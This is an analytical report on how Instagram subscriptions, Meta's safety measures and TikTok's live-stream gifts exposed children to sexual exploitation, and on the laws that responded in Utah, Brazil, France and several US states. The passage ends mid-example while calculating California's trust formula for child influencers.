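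The paper's most striking figure, a 4.4-fold increase in views, compares the lowest possible exploitation score with the highest. In a simpler comparison within channels, videos that the software classed as exploitative had about a third more views than the rest. These are correlations, and they don't show who was watching. But a parent would see the same pattern in the view counts and could conclude that such videos attract more views. A law that puts part of a child's earnings into a trust, as Illinois has done, does not stop parents from drawing that conclusion.

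### Selling subscriptions to a child's photos

In 2022 Instagram began letting people charge a monthly fee for exclusive posts. Sellers had to be adults, but parents could offer subscriptions through accounts that featured their children. The Times found dozens of these accounts charging between 99 cents and $19.99, with chat sessions offered at the top price.

*Meta Staff Found Instagram Subscription Tool Enabled Child Exploitation*, To Vima's reprint of a February 2024 Wall Street Journal article, reports that two Meta teams investigating in 2023 warned about hundreds of parent-run accounts selling content to an overwhelmingly male audience. People familiar with the reviews said that Meta had launched Instagram's paid subscription feature without basic child-safety protections. They also said that its recommendation systems were actively promoting the accounts to users Meta suspected of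 inappropriate behaviour towards children, and the subscriptions to likely paedophiles.

This evidence is stronger than anything the Journal's test accounts could provide, but the public knows of it only through the Journal's sources and the documents it described.

According to those documents, staff judged that nearly all of one sample of subscribers to parent-run accounts had shown malicious behaviour towards children. The proportion was lower on the Midwestern mother's account, at about 42 per cent of 428 subscribers, or roughly 180 people. Some of the rest were other young influencers. Staff also found that some parents discussed their children sexually with subscribers, but they did not conclude that every parent-run account set out to attract such men.

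According to the Journal's sources, Meta could have banned subscriptions to accounts that featured child models. TikTok prohibited the sale of such content, Patreon prohibited underage modelling accounts and OnlyFans prohibited minors altogether. YouTube did not ban these subscriptions outright, but told the Journal that it did not allow accounts and their followers to communicate. Instead of a ban, Meta's staff formally recommended making parents register before selling subscriptions to child-focused content so that the company could monitor them.

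Meta chose neither option and instead began to build an automated system to stop suspected paedophiles from subscribing. It expanded subscriptions to new markets before the system was ready. The system did not always work, and a man could evade it by opening a new account. Meta defended the expansion by saying that it monitored these programmes well and had no financial incentive to encourage them because it took no share of subscription payments. It did take a commission on "gifts", which followers could send separately. Even without a subscription fee, Meta could still have had a financial incentive, because it offered these payments to encourage people to post more and it sells advertising around their posts.

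To enforce a ban or keep a register, Meta only needed to recognise accounts that featured children. Its rules already required parents who ran accounts for children under 13 to identify themselves in the profile. With the automated system, Meta had to judge each buyer's intentions. If the system had caught 90 per cent of the 180 problematic subscribers on the Midwestern mother's account, 18 would have remained.

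On 4 March 2024 the State of Arkansas and 26 other States (2024) demanded that Meta stop making money from such content and prohibit child-modelling accounts. Their only evidence was the two newspapers' reporting. Meta did not prohibit the accounts. By June, however, it had told the Journal that accounts posting mainly child-focused content could no longer offer subscriptions or receive gifts, and that it was developing tools to enforce this. In August, ABC News (Australia)'s *Social media giant Instagram is allowing parents to sell exclusive content* (2024) reported that some parents were still selling subscriptions, although Meta had told the broadcaster earlier that year that the practice had ended.

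Parents could also sell content on other platforms. The Midwestern mother moved some subscription content to another platform, though most of her daughter's followers were on Instagram. *Kidfluencers and the mainstreaming of child exploitation* (Swanson Kennedy, 2025) describes a mother who used several Instagram accounts to send men to Patreon, despite Patreon's stricter rules. Swanson Kennedy works for Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of girls. Ending subscriptions on Instagram removed one source of income, but parents could still use a large Instagram following to find customers for another site.

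### Meta's measures of July 2025

Since 2021 Meta had promised not to show young people's accounts to adults its suspicious-adult classifier had flagged. That promise did not prevent the recommendations that Meta's staff found in 2023, possibly because a parent-run account formally belongs to an adult. On 23 July 2025 (The Star, *Meta launches new teen safety features, removes 635,000 accounts that sexualise children*, 2025), the company announced that it would extend some of its protections to adult-run accounts that mainly feature children.

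Meta's *Expanding Teen Account Protections and Child Safety Features* (2025) lists three changes aimed at suspicious adults. Instagram would "avoid recommending" these adults and parent-run accounts to each other, make it harder for them to find each other in search, and hide the adults' comments on the accounts' posts. Meta also planned, over the following months, to put the accounts on Instagram's strictest message settings and filter offensive comments.

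"Avoid" could mean a recommendation ban or only a ranking penalty. Either would apply only to certain pairings of viewer and child, so a grandmother could still come across a girl's dance videos, and the girl could still build an audience. Neither requires any action from parents, who might lose reach if they blocked the men themselves.

Meta also said that earlier in the year it had removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts for leaving sexualised comments on, or requesting sexual images from, adult-run accounts featuring children under 13. It removed another 500,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to the first group. Meta did not say that all the linked accounts had behaved in the same way. It also did not say how many owners of the removed accounts had returned, or how many suspicious adults still followed the girls.

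The new protections depend on Meta recognising suspicious adults, and its example of one was again someone teenagers had blocked. A man who silently watches videos of six-year-olds may never give a teenager reason to block him, and a parent who wants a large following may not block him either. Meta has other signals, including searches. A rule change that same month also lets it disable an account for liking or saving child abuse content (Schneider, 2025, *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*). But most photos on parent-run accounts are legal, and liking them does not break the rules.

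Swanson Kennedy adds that men can lie about their age, as groomers did to get around Meta's message limits. For six years her group has posed as a teenager on a research account that follows 1,700 underage girls. In October 2025 she wrote that Instagram still recommended preteen girls to the account. A filter for suspicious adults may never have applied to it, so her observation doesn't show that the filter failed.

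Other outside tests examined different protections. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, published in September 2025 by the children's advocacy group Fairplay, concerns accounts held by teenagers. Fairplay says the testing took place in March, June and July. Its *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children* reports that Instagram recommended Reels of children as young as six to some of the test accounts. A broader test in 2026 covered 86 safety features for young people on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Horváth's *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten* (2026) reports that 51 of them either did not protect users properly or were too hard for a child to find.

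No one outside Meta appears to have published a test of the July 2025 measures for parent-run accounts. Such a test would be hard to interpret, because outsiders can't see which adults Meta has flagged. If Instagram recommended young dancers' accounts to a test account, the filter might have failed, or Meta might never have considered the test account suspicious. Meta could tell which by counting how often it recommends parent-run accounts to flagged adults, and how many of those adults still follow such accounts.

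## TikTok's live streams and the money viewers send to minors

TikTok added live streaming, which it calls TikTok LIVE, in 2019. The person streaming, known as the host, talks to viewers while they type comments and send virtual gifts, which the host can exchange for money. A man watching a live stream can therefore offer a teenager money for what she does next, whereas a man who subscribed to a girl's photos on Instagram paid for whatever her parent chose to post.

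Most of the public evidence comes from the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Notice of Filing of Less-Redacted, Public Complaint* (2025). Utah sued TikTok in June 2024 and released this fuller version of its complaint in January 2025. The complaint quotes TikTok's internal reports, surveys and staff chats, but Utah's lawyers chose the passages, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

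### How a gift becomes money

TikTok places live streams among the recorded videos on the For You page. According to the complaint, nearly 17 million of TikTok's 83 million daily users in the United States watched live streams every day in 2022. More than 110,000 people streamed each day, for an hour on average.

To send a gift, a viewer buys coins, which cost about a cent each on TikTok's website, and spends them on an animated picture that appears in the stream's chat. The cheapest gift costs one coin, and a lion costs 29,999, or about $300. TikTok then credits the host with "diamonds", using a formula it does not disclose, and the host converts them into dollars through PayPal. Viewers who send more gifts unlock exclusive ones, and hosts can compete in contests designed to bring in more gifts.

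TikTok keeps about half the money, according to its December 2022 article for prospective hosts. An employee also mentions a "50% rev share" in a message that appears in the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Unsealed Redaction Highlights* (2025). It is less clear whether the split applies to what viewers pay or to what remains after fees. Utah calculates that the host gets at most $150 from a $300 lion gift, but it also describes her share as 50 per cent of TikTok's net revenue. Coins bought through a phone's app store carry a 30 per cent fee. If that fee is deducted first, $100 of coins leaves $35 for the host and $35 for TikTok.

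Meta could at least say that it took no share of Instagram subscriptions. TikTok earns money from every gift, including those that minors receive.

Gifts can also affect which streams TikTok recommends, because a ranking formula can include predicted gifts as well as predicted viewing time. Suppose a system gives a stream one point for each minute a viewer is likely to watch and a fifth of a point for each coin he is likely to spend. One viewer would probably watch a cooking stream for four minutes and send nothing. He would probably watch a teenager's stream for three minutes, with a one in ten chance of sending a 100-coin gift. The cooking stream scores 4 and the teenager's scores 3 + 2 = 5, so the system recommends the teenager's stream. It would recommend the cooking stream to a viewer with the same tastes who never sends gifts. These numbers are invented, but any formula of this kind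 will tend to show the teenager's stream to viewers who pay.

A host also learns within seconds which of her actions bring in money, whereas a family on YouTube might take a day or two to notice that one video had attracted more views than another.

### The Forbes article and TikTok's own investigation

In April 2022 Alexandra Levine reported in Forbes that men regularly used TikTok's live streams to coax teenage girls into sexualised acts in exchange for gifts, according to The Star's *TikTok’s live video feature ‘groomed’ minors, Utah AG claims* (2025). One 14-year-old host told her viewers that they were paying her bills.

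TikTok told Forbes that it immediately revoked access to features when it found accounts that did not meet its age requirements. A TikTok employee who knew the article was coming wrote internally, "I think it's the story we've been waiting for."

TikTok then ran an investigation called Project Meramec and presented the results to staff in May 2022. The public learned of it only through Utah's lawsuit. According to Route Fifty's *New court records claim TikTok knew its LIVE feature was used to* (2025), TikTok had classified much of the complaint as confidential, and 28 of its 176 paragraphs were largely blacked out until December 2024, when Judge Coral Sanchez ordered most of the material released.

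Utah's own descriptions often go further than the passages it quotes:

| Subject | From TikTok's documents | Utah's description |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts aged 13 to 15 | 112,000 in January 2022 | "Hundreds of thousands" |
| Adults' messages to these hosts | No figure or direct quotation | A significant number, a sign of likely grooming |
| Income from gifts | "Significant revenue" from "transactional gifting" | Revenue largely from sexual content |
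| Ranking | The algorithm "prefers feeds with gifts" | TikTok knows it is promoting sexual exploitation |
| Promotion of paid sexual content | It "is pushed to TopLives" | The algorithm was working as intended |

The phrase in the last row is Utah's, whereas in the Instagram case Meta's own staff wrote that the algorithms had worked as intended.

Utah doesn't explain its figure of "hundreds of thousands", but it may have counted more than one month. In May 2022 TikTok also counted 384,833 hosts aged 16 or 17, who had streamed for more than seven million minutes, or about 18 minutes each. TikTok allowed them to host because its minimum age for hosts was then 16.

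The counts also don't show what the teenagers did on camera. Some of the 112,000 may have been talking to school friends, and Utah gives no figure for how many received gifts or sexual requests. It says "transactional gifting" amounted to a million gifts in January 2022, but doesn't say how many went to minors. Those million gifts would have cost viewers about $10,000 if each was worth one coin, or $300 million if each was a lion.

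TikTok's safety staff recognised that gifts could be part of grooming. They wrote that perpetrators use "gift giving, flattery, and gifting money" to win minors' trust.

### How minors got past the age limit

Staff explained that without meaningful age checks, minors "would typically just lie about their age." In June 2022, TikTok acknowledged in an internal document that it could not "systematically prevent minors from going LIVE or sending virtual gifts" because it had no way to verify identity.

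Yet the investigators sorted 112,000 hosts into the 13 to 15 age group. Either those users had given their real ages and TikTok had let them stream anyway, or TikTok had estimated their ages some other way. TikTok could have used any estimates it made before the streams to block them, or at least to ask for proof of age. If it made the estimates only afterwards, for the investigation, it would have needed to run the same check earlier to do this.

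TikTok also did not act on evidence it had about some individual hosts. An employee who found "numerous under 18s on LIVE" could not get their accounts banned, because the policy was not to ban people only suspected of being under 18. Utah says this makes TikTok's statement to Forbes false. The statement could still be true if TikTok withdrew live streaming only after confirming a user's age and handled account bans separately. But it would then be much less reassuring, because TikTok had few ways to confirm anyone's age.

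A programme that began in 2020 gave popular accounts further protection, including "delayed enforcement" of the rules. About 1,400 minors qualified as "elite creators". Utah does not say how many of them streamed live or received gifts.

### Whether gifts raised a stream's ranking

TikTok employees wrote that the company had "created an environment that encourages sexual content", and gave as one reason that its recommendation algorithm favored streams with gifts. This is good evidence that gifts helped a stream's ranking, because the employees were describing their own company's system and named gifts specifically rather than popularity in general.

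The passages Utah quotes from TikTok's staff don't show how much gifts affected which live streams the company promoted. In one, staff wrote that paid sexual content "incorporates tons of signals that inform the algorithm" and does well on most of the company's measures of success. A stream that attracts gifts probably also attracts comments and keeps people watching, so TikTok might have promoted many of the same streams even if its formula had ignored gifts. TikTok could test this by removing gifts from the ranking for some viewers, but Utah quotes no such experiment and no ranking weights.

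The remarks also concern sexual content in general, much of which came from adults. Staff came closest to connecting it with minors in March 2022, when they wrote that streams by women selling sexual performances had a "good amount of minors engaging in it". That could mean minors performed or watched. Staff also confirmed that TikTok had "no age-related feed strategy", so gifts presumably helped a 15-year-old's stream as much as an adult's.

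The evidence shows that viewers sent gifts to minors who were live streaming, and that TikTok recommended live streams partly based on gifts. This suggests that gifts brought more viewers to sexualised streams by minors, but nobody has published a measurement of this effect.

In two outside tests that Utah cites, one by CNN in 2023, test accounts soon received sexualised live streams. Neither test compared streams that earned gifts with similar ones that did not, so they can't establish whether gifts affect which streams TikTok recommends.

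In an internal study from December 2023, TikTok found that minors' views were likely twice as high on rule-breaking sexual streams and on streams hosted by minors as on other live streams. A 14-year-old's large audience might therefore consist mostly of other minors rather than predatory adults. TikTok could better identify who was paying her from her gifts, since it has records of who bought the coins.

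### TikTok's reply

A TikTok spokesperson accused Utah of selecting misleading quotations and old documents and leaving out their context, according to the Standard-Examiner's *New court records claim TikTok knew its LIVE feature was used to*. TikTok had responded in almost the same words three months earlier to reporting on documents in Kentucky's lawsuit (Michigan Public, 2024).

The objection has some merit. Utah writes that TikTok admitted "the cruelty" of running LIVE with its current risks to minors, but quotes only those two words, so readers can't tell what TikTok's staff called cruel.

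In another case, Utah includes enough context to check its interpretation. It quotes an employee who doubted in February 2022 that the company could "reasonably expect to increase limitations for LIVE", and concludes that TikTok deliberately delayed safety measures. A screenshot of the chat shows that the next message proposed limiting access where harm was more likely, without strangling the product's growth, and ended with "Let's try to find that balance." A colleague agreed but added that one or both of two people, whose names are redacted, did not seem keen. The full exchange reflects better on the staff than Utah's summary does, except for whoever was not keen.

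TikTok's plans for the US market in 2021 were to raise income from LIVE to $750,000 a day while reducing the rate at which it banned hosts.

### Age limits, identity checks and tools for hosts

TikTok raised the minimum age for sending and receiving gifts to 18 in December 2019, more than two years before the Forbes article. Hosts aged 16 and 17 could still stream but were not supposed to earn anything from it. If TikTok had enforced this rule, minors would have lost both the payments and any ranking advantage that gifts gave their streams.

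In October 2022 TikTok announced that hosts, too, would have to be at least 18. A spokesperson later said that an account must also have a certain number of followers before it can stream, according to NTD's *Utah Sues TikTok, Alleges App Profits From Child Sexual Exploitation*. The higher limit made enforcement simpler in one respect, because any host who was visibly a child was now breaking the rules, but a 15-year-old who had lied about being 16 could also lie about being 18.

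TikTok had a good opportunity to check a host's age when it paid her, since she had to provide an account to receive the money. It began basic identity checks in 2022, but Utah says they were for "high-risk users" and that anyone withdrawing less than $1,000 a day could avoid them. Few teenagers would have earned enough to reach that amount.

The age limit also applies to the account holder, who may not be the person on camera. In 2023 child-safety advocates told a senior TikTok director about streams in which teenagers performed while an adult controlled the account and collected the money. They had already reported the streams, and TikTok had found no violation. Instagram's protections for teenagers had a similar gap when a parent ran the account.

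TikTok let hosts mute viewers and filter words from the comments, but its staff found that most users had little experience with these tools. A host who earns money from the men in her chat also has a reason not to mute them. In June 2021 a senior employee wrote that TikTok could not yet show warning screens on live streams, and staff elsewhere described minors as "prone to ignore warnings".

The same employee suggested that TikTok consider blocking users aged 13 to 15 from watching live streams until it had reliable filters. Utah believes that TikTok never did so. Outside experts TikTok had recruited recommended a seven-second broadcast delay, which would have given moderators a brief chance to cut a stream before viewers saw it. TikTok's product team told them it was "unwilling to consider" the idea.

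### The lawsuits in 2025 and 2026

TikTok asked Judge Sanchez to dismiss the case, citing jurisdiction and federal legal protections, according to KSL's *Lawsuit alleging TikTok allows for the sexual exploitation of minors can advance*. She refused in February 2025 because, according to FOX 13's *Judge rejects TikTok request to toss lawsuit filed by Utah*, she found that the alleged conduct falls under the state's consumer sales law.

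The case still appears to be pending. In July 2026 a Utah judge set a trial for 7 June 2027, but MLex's *TikTok gets June 2027 trial date on Utah addictive design claims* (2026) says the trial covers claims that TikTok knowingly designed its features to be addictive. Those claims resemble the ones in Utah's earlier 2023 lawsuit more than the ones in the lawsuit about live streams.

Minnesota has brought a similar case, arguing that TikTok's coins and gifts amount to an unlicensed money transfer business, which has led to the sexual and financial exploitation of young users. In March 2026, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* that the case had survived TikTok's motion to dismiss. If Minnesota wins on the licensing claim, TikTok could face rules on the payments themselves, regardless of what its algorithm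 recommends.

In September 2026, TikTok agreed to usage limits and age verification to settle a broader Alabama lawsuit over young people's well-being, according to Law360's *TikTok To Pay At Least $100M, Curb Teen Use In Alabama Deal*. The existing limits on live-stream hosting and gifts depend on knowing a user's age, so age verification could make them more effective if it catches minors who claim to be adults.

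Daphne Keller (2026) reports in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that Alabama's settlement with TikTok pays the state $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Alabama therefore gains financially if other states settle, and a state that settles may never test its evidence at trial.

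## Brazil's 2025 exposé and its law on children online

On 6 August 2025 the Brazilian YouTuber Felipe Bressanim Pereira, better known as Felca, published a video about people who make money from sexualised videos of children and teenagers. Six weeks later President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed a national law on children's safety online.

The video had more than 45 million views by the middle of August, according to Itabira Online. Correio Braziliense (2025) put the figure at nearly 50 million a month later, so most views came in the first days. The video set off a national debate about *adultização*, or pushing children into adult roles, clothes or behaviour. SaferNet, which runs a Brazilian hotline for online crimes, found on 12 August that reports of child sexual abuse imagery had risen by 114 per cent since the video appeared. Some people were probably reporting old material they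 had only just learned to recognise, so the rise measures public attention better than it measures the amount of abuse.

### A demonstration with one account

Felca used a new Instagram account and interacted with certain posts until the platform recommended only suggestive content featuring children and teenagers. According to Correio Braziliense, he wanted to show how easily a user can steer the algorithm toward such content. He also found comments under innocent-looking posts that led to groups sharing more explicit material, much as comments on YouTube had in 2019.

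Felca's demonstration is weak evidence about Instagram. He used one account, chose the interactions himself and wanted a particular result. Like The Wall Street Journal's 2023 tests of Reels, it had no comparison account and can't show how many real users have such a feed.

But his result agrees with those tests and with similar ones by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Over two years, three separate testers saw Instagram respond in much the same way to this kind of behaviour.

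### The influencer and the platforms

The video named Hytalo Santos, an influencer from the north-eastern state of Paraíba who made videos with teenagers. Nine days after it came out, police arrested Santos and his husband, Israel Vicente, following an investigation that had begun in Paraíba, according to PB Agora's *Hytalo Santos completa um ano preso* (2026). Diário do Nordeste's *Hytalo Santos continua preso após Justiça da Paraíba negar recurso da defesa* (2026) reports that a court later convicted both men of producing pornographic content involving adolescents. Santos received an 11-year sentence.

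The defence filed a 140-page appeal questioning the judge's impartiality (Meio News' *Defesa de Hytalo Santos tenta anular condenação com apelação de 140 páginas* (2026)). In November 2026 a Paraíba court and then a unanimous panel of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice refused to release the two men, according to PB Agora's *STJ rejeita novo pedido de liberdade* (2026). The conviction concerns how the men made their videos and is not evidence of how platforms found an audience for them.

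Platforms responded to the exposé by removing channels, which Correio Braziliense's *Adultização* (2025) lists among the video's effects by 23 August.

### How an old bill became law in six weeks

Congress could move quickly because the bill already existed. Senator Alessandro Vieira had introduced it in 2022, and Instituto Alana (2026), a Brazilian children's rights organisation, describes three years of preparation by campaigners before the video. Felca's video probably affected the law's timing much more than its contents. A week after the video came out, Lula's chief of staff, Rui Costa, was still promising a separate government bill to make platforms answerable for users' posts (Correio Braziliense's *Proteção à criança reabre debate sobre regular redes* (2025)). Congress took up Vieira's bill instead. By 25 August the lower house had passed an amended version and party leaders in the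 Senate had asked to treat it as urgent. Congress finished work on the bill by the end of the month, and Lula signed it into law on 17 September.

Lula also shortened the wait before the law took effect to six months, so it has applied since 17 March 2026.

### What the law requires

Brazil's Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025* (2025), covers any online product or service aimed at people under 18 in Brazil or likely to be used by them, wherever the company is based. Likely use depends on how attractive and accessible a service is to minors and how much risk it carries. The text singles out services for large-scale social interaction, and Instagram, YouTube and TikTok plainly qualify.

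These services must by default give minors the most protective privacy settings available. On Instagram, that would presumably mean a private account. Platforms must also link the accounts of users up to the age of 16 to a parent's or guardian's account. Without that link, nobody may make the parental-control settings less protective than the default. Parents must be able to see which adults their child communicates with.

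A service that offers pornography or other material forbidden to minors must verify each user's age and may not simply ask for it. App stores and phone operating systems must also assess users' ages and send apps an age signal, which gives a user's age range without revealing who the user is. If the signal and the app's own estimate differ, the decree that implements the law, *Decreto nº 12.880, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026), requires the app to apply whichever protects the child more. A 14-year-old who tells Instagram she is 19 could therefore still get a teenager's protections, unless she had also got past the phone's age check or was using her mother's phone.

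The law bans behavioural profiling of minors for commercial advertising, but it does not ban using a teenager's viewing history to choose the next video, or using a man's viewing history to offer him videos of children.

The regulator can respond to a violation with a warning that allows up to 30 days to correct the problem, or with a fine of up to 10 per cent of the corporate group's revenue in Brazil. If the group has no revenue there, the fine is between R$10 and R$1,000 per registered user. The law sets a cap of R$50 million per violation, but the wording leaves some doubt about whether the cap applies to both kinds of fine. Only a court can impose the two heaviest penalties, a temporary suspension of the service and a ban.

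### Which provisions limit recommendations

Four provisions bear most directly on what a platform may promote:

| Provision | What it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Article 6 | Reasonable measures against the risk of recommending, or easing contact with, sexual exploitation, pornography and other harms | Sets no specific rule for ranking |
| Law, Article 17 | Parental tools that can control personalised recommendations and switch them off | Concerns the child's own feed |
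| Law, Article 23 | No monetisation or "boosting" of sexualised depictions of minors | Covers only payments and paid promotion |
| Decree, Article 35 | No showing, monetising or boosting of content that exposes minors to abusive or degrading situations | Leaves out ordinary videos of children |

Article 23 comes closest to addressing Felca's complaint. It bars platforms from monetising images of minors that are erotic or sexually suggestive, or that place a minor in an adult sexual setting, so it covers some material that would not count as CSAM. Monetisation includes income from views, subscriptions, donations and sponsorship. Instagram could not sell subscriptions to suggestive photos of a girl, and TikTok could not pass on gifts for a suggestive live stream by a minor. Because the ban applies to platforms, it is less clear whether it covers a leotard company that pays a mother directly.

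However, the law defines boosting as artificially increasing the reach of content in return for money or something of monetary value. Recommending a suggestive video because it is predicted to hold viewers to the end is not boosting, since nobody has paid for it. Article 23 therefore reduces the poster's incentive to publish such a video, but the platform still gains engagement by recommending it.

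An ordinary home video has even less protection. A Brazilian family's video of its children at the pool is neither suggestive nor degrading, and the family earns nothing from it. The defaults for minors don't apply because the account belongs to an adult, and the parental controls don't apply when the viewer is an adult. Neither Article 23 nor Article 35 would stop a platform from recommending the video to hundreds of strangers with a sexual interest in children.

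The remaining provision, Article 6, is broad enough to be useful but disappointingly vague. It covers recommending or easing contact with "practices" that include sexual abuse, so its wording fits suggesting a suspected groomer to a 13-year-old well. It fits less well when a platform recommends a harmless video of a child in a pool to the same man. The regulator could argue that his use of the video is a form of exploitation, but where the decree applies Article 6 to gambling and alcohol, it describes the danger as children's contact with these products. On that reading, the article protects children who watch videos and only incidentally those who appear in them.

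The decree does more for children whom adults film regularly. If a monetised or boosted account habitually exploits a child's image or daily routine, the platform must ask for court authorisation and remove the content if there is none. This rule applies whether or not anyone judges a photo suggestive, so it could reach many of the parent-run accounts that attract adult men. But a parent could avoid it by giving up the income and keeping the account public, and the platform could then keep recommending the account.

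### The regulator's first months

The National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) enforces the law. Baker McKenzie's *Brazil Regulates the Children and Adolescents Online Safety Act* explains that a second decree gave the agency a new structure, 66 more senior and specialist posts and, from 8 April 2026, full autonomy. Companies report suspected abuse to the Federal Police.

In June the agency began to check whether companies verified users' ages, starting with 18 sites that account for 98 per cent of pornography traffic in Brazil (TeleSíntese, *ANPD inicia fiscalização de sites pornográficos*, 2026). In August it fined TikTok's owner, ByteDance, R$153.7 million for five violations. It imposed the fine under Brazil's older data protection law, not the new law, for past handling of minors' data without a valid legal basis, and ByteDance could appeal (ANPD, 2026).

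ByteDance also agreed to a compliance plan that limits recommendations for people who use TikTok in Brazil without an account. They will get very little personalisation, only videos suitable for all ages, and no live streams. With almost no data about a viewer, the system can't tailor recommendations to an interest in watching children. Someone with that interest can still open an account, though, and the plan's main change for account holders is stricter default privacy for those under 16.

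The agency also ordered Discord, a chat service organised around group conversations, to suspend live video as a preventive measure after finding failures in its protections against serious abuse. *O caso Discord e o teatro de segurança da ANPD* (Haikal and Becker, 2026) calls the order security theatre and questions its proportionality, its effect on competition and the agency's power to issue it. The law gives the last objection some support, because it allows only courts to impose suspension as a penalty. However, the agency's order was preventive and affected only some features, so that restriction may not apply.

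None of these actions concerned which adults a platform shows children's videos to.

According to *ECA Digital* (Claudio, 2026), platforms with more than a million registered users under 18 in Brazil had to publish their first six-monthly reports by 17 September 2026. The reports must give the number of complaints and moderation decisions and the results of risk assessments. Platforms don't have to report how often they recommended minors' accounts to adults they already suspected, but the law requires them to give approved researchers and journalists free access to data for studying effects on children. If the agency interprets that duty generously, researchers could carry out the kind of audit that two US senators asked YouTube for in 2019.

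Much of the detail is still missing. Victor Oliveira Fernandes, Brazil's national secretary for digital rights, writes that the decree bans infinite scroll and autoplay (*Brazil Banned Addictive Design. The Crucial Regulatory Choices Are Still Ahead*, 2026). The decree itself refers to starting new content without a request, which probably means autoplay but, read literally, describes any recommendation feed. The agency will have to decide how broadly the phrase applies, and it may not be the only body writing the rules. Machado da Costa (2026), in *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs*, reports that the industry fears other parts of the government are competing to write them. Claudio writes that targeted enforcement on age checks will start in January 2027.

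### Privacy and free expression

Age checks affect adults as well, since a site can't identify its underage visitors without checking everyone else. Claudio, who runs a security company, warns against solving one problem by exposing people's personal data. The law bars companies from using age-check data for anything else, and the decree requires them to delete images of identity documents immediately and forbids tracking the sites where a person has proved their age. These rules are strong, but users can't easily confirm that a company has deleted a scan of their passport.

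The law also bars regulations that lead to mass or indiscriminate surveillance. This could limit the agency's power to require suspicious-adult classifiers, which score the behaviour of very large numbers of innocent people. Platforms' existing voluntary use of these classifiers would raise a separate question under data protection law.

The risk to free expression comes mainly from removals. A platform must take down content that violates children's rights when a victim, a prosecutor or a recognised children's organisation reports it, without waiting for a court. A company that fears a fine has good reason to remove doubtful posts, including a survivor's account of abuse or a sex education video. The law exempts journalism, forbids anonymous reports and lets the person who posted the content appeal. The decree spares companies from penalties for isolated failures to remove and report abuse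 material.

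## Laws on child influencers in the United States and France

In 1939, California passed the Coogan Law, named after a young film star whose mother and stepfather had spent his earnings. The law requires 15 per cent of a young performer's gross earnings to go into a trust, but it deals with contracts between a child and a third party, such as a studio. A parent who films a child at home is not a third party, so the child had no claim to the advertising money the parent collected.

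Platforms' age limits added to the problem because young children can't hold accounts, so the account and its income belong to a parent. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Young vloggers gain protections child actors achieved over past 80 years* (2023) made this argument for a new state law, citing a CBS News estimate that a child influencer with a million followers can earn $10,000 or more for one sponsored post. Illinois already had a labour law to safeguard child actors' earnings, but children in family videos had no such protection.

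France and several American states have given child influencers a share of the income they generate, and some of the laws also let them demand that videos be removed. Most of the sponsors were concerned with pay and privacy rather than predatory audiences. But some parents accept male followers because a large following brings income, so giving children part of that income could also change how much parents post.

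### France's approval system and its missing thresholds

France's law of October 2020 treats some parents as employers. The final text, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l’exploitation commerciale de l’image d’enfants* (2020), requires anyone whose business is making videos mainly about a child under 16, for profit on a video-sharing platform, to get official approval first. A 2023 law extended the rules to social networks such as Instagram.

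Approval lasts a year. *Publication of decree on commercial exploitation of the image of children* (Blocman, 2022) explains that a committee whose members include a judge, a doctor and an education official gives its opinion on each application. According to *Enfants influenceurs* (2025), a guide for parents from the French digital-parenting group OPEN, the required documents include a medical certificate and a description of the filming conditions, the type of content and how the family will distribute it. The authorities can withdraw approval at any time. The Caisse des dépôts, a public financial institution, holds the child's earnings until the child is 18.

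Many family videos don't resemble a job, because nobody directs the child or sets her hours. French law regulates these more lightly. Parents must file a declaration once the videos pass a certain number, total length or income. Once income passes the threshold, further earnings go to the Caisse des dépôts, except for any share the authorities leave to the parents. Advertisers who pay for product placement must ask whether the family is above the income threshold. If it is, they must pay the Caisse directly or face a fine of €3,750. Direct payment is sensible because it prevents the parents from spending the money.

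The lighter system has not worked, because the government did not set the thresholds. *Influence et réseaux sociaux* (Delaporte and Vojetta, 2026), a report the prime minister commissioned from a member of parliament and a former member, found that both necessary decrees were still missing more than five years after the law passed. It also reported that a parliamentary inquiry into TikTok had shown how little people knew about the rules. OPEN's guide tells parents that the law applies as soon as there is profit, which is a reasonable summary of the approval system but too optimistic about the rest.

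Delaporte and Vojetta also wanted to drop the condition that the child be the main subject. A toddler who wanders through her mother's cooking videos every day, for example, is not the main subject of any of them. They took this proposal from the French child-protection group e-Enfance, whose *Childhood and influence* describes the 2020 law as partly inoperative.

In February 2024 France passed a second law, which applies whether or not a family earns money. The final text, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à garantir le respect du droit à l’image* (2024), makes both parents responsible for protecting their child's image rights and requires them to involve the child according to age and maturity. If the parents disagree, a judge can forbid one of them from posting anything about the child without the other's permission. If their posts seriously harm the child's dignity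 or moral integrity, a relative, or a person or child-welfare service that has taken the child in, can ask a judge for control of the child's image rights.

When both parents want the account to grow, the first of these powers is useless, and the second requires someone close to the child to go to court. The legal scholar Mallevaey (2024) asked in the title of *Loi du 19 février 2024 sur le droit des enfants* whether the law was a perfect illustration of an incoherent, useless and incomplete text.

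### What four American states require

Illinois passed its law in 2023, and it took effect on 1 July 2024. The law-review comment *Kidfluencer Protection* credits it with inspiring similar laws in other states. California and Minnesota followed in 2024 and Utah in March 2025. In 2025, lawmakers in 16 states introduced bills to put part of child creators' earnings in trust, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation.

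The formulas can give very different results for the same family. In a hypothetical example, a family channel earns $10,000 a month from 400 minutes of video. A nine-year-old daughter appears in every video and is on screen or being discussed for 160 of those minutes, or 40 per cent of the content.

The formula in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 764* (2024) multiplies three numbers:

amount owed = child's share of the minutes × earnings from videos that feature the child × 0.65

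For this family, that is 0.40 × $10,000 × 0.65 = $2,600 a month. The parents keep $7,400.

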